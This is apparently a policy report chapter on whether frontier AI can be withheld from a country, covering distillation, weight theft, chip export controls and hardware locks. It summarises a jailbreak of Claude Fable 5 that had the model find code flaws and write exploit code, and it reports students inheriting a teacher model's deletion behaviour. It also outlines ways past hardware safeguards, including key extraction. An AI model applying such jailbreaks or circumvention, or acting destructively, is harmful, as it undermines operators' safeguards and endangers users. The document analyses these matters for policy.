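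Some of the burden falls on legitimate customers. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, and since late September the company has charged for some of the requests the filter blocks. If Lusara's hospitals, ministries and companies sent ten million requests a day, a filter with an error rate just under 0.1% would wrongly block almost 10,000 of them.

### What passes to the student

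Experiments on small models suggest that some abilities transfer easily through another model's output and others hardly at all. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports training an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters on the output of three commercial models. Its score on school-level word problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55% when it learned from the commercial models' reasoning, but only to 3% when it learned from questions and answers alone. The reasoning helped much less on harder competition problems, where the model scored between 12% and 16% with it and 11% with questions and answers alone.

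This supports Anthropic's decision to protect the reasoning. But the student model's starting score was so low that it may mostly have been learning how to set out an answer. Meta, which developed the model, reports that its own fine-tuned version scores about 78% on the same word problems, so the model could already be trained to solve most of them.

Larger students may have less to gain. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes tests of a method that adjusts the student's probabilities to match the teacher's:

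| Student's size | Change on olympiad mathematics | Change on short programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | +4.3 points | +3.7 points |
| 1.7 billion | +2.6 | +2.4 |
| 4 billion | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| 8 billion | −1.0 | +0.6 |

The two largest students gained almost nothing, although they had plenty of room to improve. But other methods have done better with students of similar size. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), students could consult a teacher during long tasks but had access only to its replies. After this training, a student with 9 billion parameters scored 9.9 points higher on a test of command-line work and 4.4 points higher on a test of software repair, without the teacher's help during the tests.

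The same experiment shows how much of the improvement depended on a deliberate training step. The full method scored 59.8 on the team's own tasks, compared with 47.5 for students that consulted the teacher but skipped the step that trains its advice into the student, and 52.1 for students that never consulted the teacher and learned from their own successes. So using a good model doesn't by itself improve the customer's own model. Lusara's hospitals could use a hosted model for years without creating a rival to it, unless somebody deliberately trained one on the results.

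A student model can also inherit unwanted behaviour from its teacher. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment with a teacher that tended to delete things. Its students chose deletion in 35.5% of cases on average, compared with 1.2% before training, although individual training runs ranged from 9% to 60%. A government that distilled a foreign model in a hurry might therefore get behaviour it didn't want and wouldn't think to test for.

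The White House said in April that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the original's full performance. Noah Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this no longer always holds, citing the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says that Z.ai extracted cyber abilities from American models to develop a later version, GLM-5.3, and that an American government testing centre rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If Anthropic is right, a restricted ability spread from a hosted model to one that is free to download. But nobody outside Z.ai knows how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the extracted data.

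### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once and can modify it freely. Toner says a leading model's file is several terabytes, which makes it awkward but possible to steal. The thefts she lists involved secrets other than weights. In 2023 an intruder took details of OpenAI's methods from its internal messages. In January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of taking chip designs and other files, and in spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data.

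Sharing a model's weights increases the number of people who could leak them. In February 2023 Meta gave its first Llama models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. If fifty countries each held a licensed copy of a frontier model, and each copy independently had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 64%, compared with 2% for a single copy. One leak is enough to make the model available to everyone. This is a strong argument for hosted access over the licensed local copies that Lusara might prefer.

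### How far behind everyone else is

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. The British government's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

These figures do not measure leakage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a developer with little computing power can catch up: inventing better methods, copying others' innovations, or training on a rival's outputs. Only the last is distillation. Many open-weight developers publish their methods along with their models, so other developers can build on them. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming. CNAS points out that this could be because those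 abilities are the easiest to distil, or because Chinese companies have concentrated on what customers pay for.

The lag may also be longer than it looks, because it is usually measured from one public release to another. Developers use their best models internally before releasing them, or restrict access to them, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. People without access to these models can't distil them.

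Anthropic's new defences offer a rough test of how much distillation mattered. If it mattered most, the lag should grow over the next year, provided the defences hold and other companies adopt similar ones. If the lag stays at about four months, independent work probably contributed more than the American agencies believed.

### Falling costs and a growing number of buyers

Even if nothing leaked, the same ability would become cheaper to reproduce every year. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Tobias Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines what this means for a regime that tries to keep a dangerous ability from people it doesn't trust. An actor has reason to acquire the ability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As hardware and algorithms improve, the cost falls and this becomes true for more actors. The number of actors the regime is willing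 to allow doesn't rise to match, so it has more of them to stop and enforcement takes more work.

A hypothetical example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose an ability initially costs $900 million to reproduce. The cost falls by two-thirds each year, and each fall doubles the number of actors who think it worth paying. The regime allows five actors to have the ability and spends $10 million a year on monitoring and stopping each of the others, from a total budget of $300 million a year.

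| Year | Cost to reproduce | Actors who want it | Actors to stop | Cost of stopping them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | 5 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $300 million | 10 | 5 | $50 million |
| 2 | $100 million | 20 | 15 | $150 million |
| 3 | $33 million | 40 | 35 | $350 million |
| 4 | $11 million | 80 | 75 | $750 million |

The regime runs out of money just before the end of the third year, although nobody has relaxed its rules. Export controls that doubled the cost of reproducing the ability would delay the failure by only about seven and a half months, because that cost falls so quickly. Cheaper monitoring would help more. If the regime paid $150 million a year for a monitoring system plus only $2 million per actor, it would last until year four. Sytsma recommends investing in this kind of enforcement, whose cost rises slowly as the number of actors grows.

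He doesn't expect controls on the models to last for ever, and suggests building defences while they are in place. Even with a model's advice, for example, someone making a biological weapon needs materials and equipment. Those may stay scarce, and governments can keep controlling them after the models have spread. Such controls would suit Lusara, which wants the model and has no use for the materials. They would work less well against cyber attacks, where an attacker needs little more than a computer and a target.

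*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a formal model of when it is worth withholding an AI system's weights. If adversaries acquire the ability anyway at a rate of λ per year, and people discount future harm at a rate of ρ, then withholding reduces the harm to λ/(λ + ρ) of what adversaries could have done with immediate access. With ρ at 10% a year, if adversaries need five years on average, λ is 0.2 and withholding prevents a third of the harm. If they need four months, λ is 3 and it prevents about 3%. Withholding can also slow down defenders, so for some values controlled access is better in the model when the ability spreads slowly, and broad release is better when it spreads fast.

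That 3% probably understates the value of four months. The calculation assumes that harm occurs at a steady rate, but if a new model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders may repair the worst of them in the first few months.

### One chip, two jobs

Training and running a model both consist mainly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Running a model takes roughly two calculations per token for every parameter in use. Training takes about six, because the computer also works out how to adjust each parameter. It has to store several extra numbers per parameter, and the chips have to exchange their adjustments constantly. A training cluster therefore needs more memory and faster connections, but not a different kind of chip.

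A manufacturer can still make a chip much better at one job than the other. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with American export rules:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second (16-bit) | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Speed of reading memory | 3.35 terabytes per second | 4.0 terabytes per second |

A model generating text one word at a time spends much of its time reading weights from memory, so the H20 can generate text about as fast as the H100 or faster. Training depends more on raw calculation, and the H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed at that. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100, which makes training slow and expensive but still possible.

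DeepSeek has published unusually detailed figures on its own hardware. They all refer to the H800, another Nvidia chip made for China:

| Job | Chips | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one copy of the V3 model, ready to answer | About 16 | For as long as it is in use |
| Serve DeepSeek's users worldwide in early 2025 | About 1,800 on average | All day |
| Train V3 from scratch | 2,048 | 57 days |
| Turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model, mostly by reinforcement learning | 512 | About 12 days in all |

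The company therefore needed about as many chips to serve its customers as to train the model. The training figures leave out failed experiments, but the similarity is still a problem for anyone who wants to supply Lusara with enough chips to use AI and too few to build it. If three million Lusarans each received 10,000 tokens a day, serving them at DeepSeek's efficiency would take about 320 chips. If software agents raised demand tenfold, Lusara would need about 3,200 chips, enough to train a model like V3 from scratch in five weeks.

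It still couldn't train a frontier model, because the largest clusters now have more than 100,000 chips. A cap on the number of chips could therefore allow ordinary use while preventing frontier training for some time, at least for a small country. But it wouldn't restrict models that were at the frontier a year or two ago. A country with a hundred million people would also have a good argument for a far larger allowance.

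Research needs even less hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) cites a finding that around half of the new methods used in two major models came from work on fewer than eight H100s or their equivalent. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea still works in a large model, so later stages of research are easier to detect.

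### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and then has its weights adjusted based on the results. The attempts are inference, and they often take more computing than the adjustments. The chips that run the attempts don't need fast connections to each other. They can receive the latest weights, work on their own for a while and send back the results. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it had trained this way on computers that volunteers around the world contributed.

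The H20 suits this work well because it is best at generating text. A Lusaran data centre with only inference chips could therefore do most of the computing for a round of reinforcement learning, and a much smaller number of ordinary chips could do the rest.

Synthetic data causes a similar problem. Chips used to answer patients' questions by day could be used at night to generate mathematics exercises for training a new model, and a meter would record much the same activity for both jobs. A developer with too few chips can also use a hosted model to generate the data. CNAS points out that distillation lets Chinese companies use less of their own computing power, because the American provider's chips generate the training data. In that sense, hosted access already supplies some of the computing power that chip restrictions are meant to withhold.

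### Limits built into the hardware

In 2021, when people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, Nvidia tried to restrict how its chips were used. It released cards that ran at about half speed when they detected mining. A few weeks after the first went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had restored full speed on most of the cards. Mining is a single well-known calculation, so it is much easier to recognise than training AI models.

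Proposals for AI chips are more careful, and they fall into a few types.

**Limits on connecting chips.** Each chip would receive a digital identity at installation, along with a list of the few other chips it may exchange data with at high speed. A slower connection would carry questions in and answers out. Users would hardly notice the slower connection, but in a training run on thousands of chips, the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Researchers at RAND proposed a version of this in 2024.

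DeepSeek's training of V3 on H800 chips suggests that a mild limit on communication between chips can be overcome. The H800's connections to neighbouring chips run at less than half the speed of the H100's, but DeepSeek arranged the work so that the chips had less to exchange. Google DeepMind had already shown in 2023 that small models could be trained with about 500 times less communication than usual. A stricter limit would be harder to overcome, but it would also make the largest models more expensive to run, because serving them efficiently can involve many connected chips. DeepSeek's design for V3 spread part of that work over 320 chips.

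A server in a known place can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key, and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software of this kind that customers could choose to install.

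*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats knowing where chips are as a central part of non-proliferation. A location check could support the ledger that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, and it would help catch smugglers. But the check is reliable only if the key stays secret, and even if a chip stayed in Lusara's capital as promised, anyone could still use it over the internet.

A metered chip could count its calculations, or occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it holds in memory, and inspectors could compare these records with what the owner has declared. Fingerprints are probably the most promising way to tell training from ordinary use, because the weights keep changing only during training. They could also expose chips that were helping with reinforcement learning, since those have to load new weights repeatedly. They couldn't detect a chip generating synthetic data, because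 that doesn't change the weights.

Scher also considers chips that would run only models whose weights carry a valid signature from a regulator, so nobody could use the chips for training. But Lusara's university would then need the regulator's permission every time it fine-tuned a model on the national language.

Under remote licensing, a chip would work only for a set time or number of calculations before it needed a new licence. The chip would produce a random number, the supplier would sign it, and the chip would check the signature before continuing. Intel already sells server processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence. In 2025 the researcher James Petrie published a design for AI chips with thousands of small, separate off-switches spread across each chip, so that disabling a few of them would not bypass the licence. The design has not been built. Nvidia has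 publicly opposed building any kill switch into chips, arguing that hackers would find it too.

All of these depend on a chip holding secrets that its owner cannot extract, which is hard to achieve. In October 2025 American university researchers with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 worth of equipment extracted secret keys that current processors are supposed to protect. They could then falsify some of the assurances that servers provide about their Nvidia chips. Manufacturers can make such attacks harder, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering, but a government with a good laboratory and plenty of time would still be much harder to stop than a smuggler.

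A software update could add some of these limits, but others require new chips and would take effect slowly, because the old chips would stay in use for years. In 2026, Scher still described some of the mechanisms in his catalogue as not ready to use.

### Data centres under the supplier's control

The supplier can avoid most of these difficulties by renting computing capacity to Lusara instead of handing over the chips. Its own staff could run a data centre reserved for Lusara, either in the supplier's country or in Lusara. They would see how many chips each job used and how the chips communicated, so they could stop a large training run without relying on secrets inside the hardware.

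A data centre in Lusara would create local jobs, give faster service and keep hospital records in the country, but the government could seize it. Licences for the chips would help deter seizure even if they were imperfect, because the supplier would need only enough security to make seizure not worthwhile. If each licence lasted a month, a government that took over the data centre would have working chips for a few weeks. It would then have to get round the locks, which would take a long time and might fail.

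The same monthly licence would let the supplier shut down the data centre remotely. Lusara could ask for a longer licence, say two years, or for a neutral body that issued renewals as long as both sides kept the agreement. A longer licence would give Lusara time to find another supplier, but a government that had seized the chips could also use them until it expired.

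## Chip controls: how states responded when an input was withheld

In January 2025 the United States planned to supply much of the world with advanced chips through data centres whose security it had approved, and to cap the chips that most countries could buy outside them. It dropped the plan after four months. American controls on chips for China began in 2022 and are still in force, so governments have had several years to respond to limits on a key input.

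The United States wrote the chip rules alone and offered China almost nothing in return for going without the chips. China's response therefore shows what a large state does when a rival refuses to sell it something it needs, but not whether a state would accept limits as part of a deal that compensated it.

### The controls on China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of sensitive goods, restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines that make them. According to the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the aim was to keep certain foreign military and intelligence services from developing advanced AI and weapons modelling. The Bureau extended the controls to more countries in 2023, and in December 2024 it added the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

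Nvidia designed several weaker chips to stay within the limits, but both governments kept changing their minds about what Chinese companies could buy:

| Nvidia chip | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Stopped sales in 2022 | Complained to the World Trade Organization |
| A800, H800 | Allowed sales until October 2023 | Let companies buy them |
| H20 | Stopped sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July | Discouraged purchases from summer 2025 |
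| H200 | Allowed sales under conditions from January 2026 | Held back most imports |

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, though two generations behind Nvidia's best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the American conditions for exporting it to China. Nvidia could send China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips bound for China, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they passed through the country. Nvidia had earlier agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue.

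Security was probably not the only motive, since a tariff doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. A column in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, argues that most recent trade restrictions imposed in the name of security were really meant to protect domestic industry, although the writer thinks it may be too soon to assume the same of AI.

### What the diffusion rule offered

The *Framework* of January 2025, usually called the diffusion rule, divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could go on buying chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and about twenty other places could buy almost none. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, formed a middle tier that included India, Brazil, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states.

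A middle-tier country could get chips in four ways. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives most of the limits in numbers of advanced GPUs, roughly equivalent to Nvidia's H100:

| How the chips arrive | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 GPUs a year for each buyer, with no licence and no effect on the country's cap |
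| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 GPUs per country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with Washington |
| Approved data centres of a local company | About 40,000 GPUs per company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Approved data centres of an American or allied company | Up to 7% of the company's worldwide AI computing power in any one country |

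The same national cap applied to every middle-tier country, regardless of population. Lusara, with twelve million people, could have bought one GPU for every 240 people, while India could have bought one for roughly every 28,000. If a quarter of Lusara's people used AI heavily, they might need about 3,200 chips at DeepSeek's efficiency, far below the cap. The same share of India's people would need over 370,000, more than seven times the cap.

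India could have made up the difference with approved data centres, because several companies could each have qualified for a separate allowance. But those companies would have had to meet American security standards, pass a review by several American agencies and disclose their ties to China. In effect, the rule limited how much computing power a large country could have without American supervision.

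The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it added no restrictions on publishing open-weight models or using models through apps and APIs. A hospital in Lusara could therefore have kept using a frontier model over the internet, regardless of its access to chips.

Even while restricting chips, the US government did not think the benefits of advanced AI could be fully separated from them. It would have had little reason to offer chips abroad if hosted access were enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that it would be "impossible to realize the full economic and social benefits" of advanced AI unless trusted organisations abroad could get large numbers of chips or the models themselves. Foreign companies might find valuable uses that American ones would miss, and American companies needed data centres abroad to serve their customers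 well.

It tried instead to keep other countries a little behind. The allowances for approved local companies were meant to stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. This resembles Stafford and Trager's deal, but their laggard gives up research, while middle-tier countries could train any model short of the frontier.

### Objections and withdrawal

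Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about the restrictions on the other members. They argued that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits because the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The tiers also divided the EU's single market, because a company could build a large data centre more easily in Germany than in neighbouring Poland.

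Nvidia called the rule misguided in a statement the same day. It said the government was trying to control technology already in ordinary gaming computers, and that the rule would weaken American companies without improving security. Microsoft supported the security standards but objected to the limits on quantity. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February that customers in middle-tier countries feared a shortage of American technology would restrict their economic growth, and he warned that they would turn to China.

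The complaint Smith described matters for any agreement on AI, even though these companies had chips and computing services to sell and so had reason to predict the worst. Few middle-tier countries probably owned close to 50,000 advanced GPUs at the time, so most were worried about what they might need later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic power may depend on how many chips it has to run them. A cap that seems generous today could then limit the size of a country's workforce.

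The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Emery-Xu and colleagues had predicted that such pressure would loosen controls. However, a new president who wanted to undo his predecessor's policies might have withdrawn the rule anyway. Because the rule was never enforced, nobody knows whether middle-tier countries would have complied with it, sought approval for their data centres or turned to Chinese suppliers.

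The Commerce Department also tried to discourage them from buying Chinese chips. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls. The department soon softened the wording, but the guidance suggests that if Lusara's first supplier cut it off and it turned to a second, as it would hope to do, the first might try to punish it.

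In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of American companies could propose complete packages for particular countries, from chips and data centres to models and applications. According to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Boosts AI Chip and Software Exports to Friendly Nations Worldwide*, the government could support these packages with loans, guarantees, investment and insurance against political risk, but the exports had to comply with American controls. The packages offered countries far more technology than hosted access alone, but countries that accepted them would rely on the United States for every part of the system.

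### China's response

China's chip industry was already trying to replace American products, but its output was small. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei had also relied on a foreign manufacturer for some of its earlier chips. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than two million of their main components after intermediaries hid who the customer was.

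Huawei came closer to matching Nvidia in the quality of its chips than in the quantity. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly found that Huawei's Ascend 910C had about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running models, though the H100 was by then more than two years old. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the AI chips Huawei made that year had about 5% of the combined computing power of those Nvidia made, and that this share would fall to about 2% by 2027.

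Smuggled chips covered part of the shortage. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. If the central estimate is about right, the number smuggled was large relative to Huawei's output but far below the millions of chips Nvidia sells worldwide.

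Chinese developers continued to produce strong models. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia was allowed to sell in China until late 2023, so the model is better evidence of a gap in the early controls than of success without American chips. More relevantly, Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 of its own chips. But Huawei had designed the chips itself, and DeepSeek reportedly had so much trouble training its next model on Huawei chips that it went back to Nvidia's for training and used Huawei's only for inference.

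The Chinese government then began turning down American chips that the US government was willing to sell. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in its H20 chip and discouraged companies from buying it. In September, they reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China.

They treated the H200 in much the same way. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but deliveries were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August China began allowing imports case by case. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

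Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of this generation of chips to China for the quarter ending in October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, so either Nvidia sold most of the Hong Kong stock outside that quarter or the 600,000 figure is too high.

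Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but did not explain why. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had lobbied for the shipments, had left the company the week before. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). American policy therefore had little to do with most of the delay.

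### Did the controls slow China or push it to catch up?

Chinese companies' efforts to get round the controls are the best evidence that the controls slowed China. The companies paid smugglers and rented chips in foreign data centres, which would have made little sense if domestic chips had been as good and as plentiful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

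The effect on the models themselves is harder to see. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which suggests that a severe chip shortage has produced only a modest lag. Better methods and distillation may have made up for some of the missing hardware. The shortage may instead have limited how many people could use the models, because every answer needs computing power. If so, the controls restricted the economic benefits more effectively than the technology, which is the opposite of what a non-proliferation regime is meant to do.

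Huang was the best-known advocate of the view that the controls helped China's chip industry. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market. He had a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible. Chinese developers used to prefer Nvidia's chips and their software. Once they couldn't rely on getting Nvidia's chips, they had a reason to adapt their programs for Huawei's, which gave Huawei revenue and experience. By August 2026, James was describing domestic chips as having cornered the Chinese market, although import restrictions kept out much of the competition.

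China would have pursued self-sufficiency even without the 2022 controls. Its 2015 industrial plan already aimed to make 70% of core components domestically by 2025, and the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories in 2020. The controls probably both deprived Chinese developers of a great deal of computing power for several years and gave domestic chipmakers customers they would otherwise have struggled to win.

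China's refusal of the H200 suggests that access to an input may not satisfy a state if the supplier can withdraw it. Washington had stopped and restarted sales of the H20 within about three months, so China had good reason to expect the same again. As with Europe's satellites, industrial ambition may also explain the refusal, since keeping out the H200 protected Huawei. Either way, China could refuse because it had its own chip industry, which Lusara lacks.

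China could also withhold inputs in return. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets, and later suspended some of those restrictions as part of a trade truce with the United States. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the suspension of a separate ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026. Such leverage lets a state bargain over controls it never agreed to. Few countries in the middle tier had comparable leverage.

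### National computing programmes

Several governments that were not under such strict controls also decided that they wanted chips at home. By June 2026 the Gulf states, India and the European Union all had large programmes, and all of them relied mainly on Nvidia:

| | What they bought or planned | What foreign control remained |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | American permission in November 2025 for G42, a state-linked company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips; a campus in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of power | American licences with security and reporting conditions; American companies were reportedly to use most of the campus |
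| Saudi Arabia | The same allowance for Humain, a state-owned company | The same licensing conditions |
| India | Subsidised use of more than 38,000 GPUs, which private Indian companies own | American rules on resale, and dependence on foreign chips for expansion |
| European Union | About 24,000 Nvidia chips in the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany; plans for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | The same dependence on foreign chips and American rules |

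The programmes gave these governments different kinds of independence. India's gives local developers cheap computing power for models in Indian languages that a foreign company might neglect. JUPITER is a European public machine, so no foreign cloud provider can close a researcher's account. Neither programme would protect its users for long if the United States stopped selling chips, because today's hardware will be out of date within a few years.

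The Gulf programmes came closest to a negotiated exchange. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Both companies also gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances. The UAE later received chips under American supervision. G42's allowance alone would have exceeded the 50,000-GPU cap that the diffusion rule set for a whole country, because a GB300 is several times as powerful as an H100.

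This suggests that some states will accept intrusive conditions and give up a rival supplier in return for access to AI. But these states received the restricted input itself, in data centres on their own territory, and they could already use American models through an API. Both countries also want to sell computing power abroad, partly to depend less on oil income, so their preference for chips doesn't prove that hosted access gives ordinary users too little. Lusara would have much less to offer, as it has neither cheap energy nor billions of dollars to invest in American companies.

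### The rule of November 2026

Renting out chips lets the supplier keep control of them, and American rules used to mostly not restrict it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything. Chinese developers could therefore rent chips they could not import, in Malaysia for example.

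In mid-November 2026 the United States moved to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies, or companies from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. That is a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3, and less than half the number it needed to serve its users in early 2025. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but it has no general exemption for customers who only want to run models.

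The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries if they report on them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says these reports are due every month. Shortly before the rule was released, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose the GPUs they import and the power they use. Malaysia seems to have chosen closer supervision rather than risk losing its supply, whereas China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

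The same rule formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its provisions for approved data centres. The new rule was in force by early December, although the public could still comment until January. The United States had dropped the national caps but had shown that it could restrict five friendly countries without their consent.

The United States can also change the terms after a sale. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that chips already running in a foreign data centre may need American authorisation if the owner starts using them to serve restricted customers. The owner of a Lusaran data centre could buy chips without special conditions, sign up a Chinese company years later, and then need Washington's permission to serve it.

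## The June 2026 suspension of foreign access to two frontier models

Five months before it restricted remote access to chips, the United States claimed a similar power over models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone that evening. Until then, the kind of cut-off that Lusara's cabinet fears most had been largely hypothetical.

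### The order

Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to vetted organisations. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

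The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence before supplying the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff.

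Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans also lost access to the two models, but Anthropic's other models remained available.

Another law firm, Mayer Brown, doubts that the Commerce Department had the authority it claimed. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had said in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence services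 in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied equally to Canadian civilians.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress questioned it in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

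None of this gives Lusara much protection. *The US government can shut off access to AI at will*, by academics at the Queensland University of Technology, predicts that Washington would simply change its regulations if a legal challenge succeeded.

### Whether Fable was dangerous

Anthropic disputed the grounds the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details, but that the government seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, known flaws, and that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

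The report behind the order came from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code. If that is right, the order did not deny foreigners any of the dangerous capabilities Amazon found, because a Chinese model already offered them.

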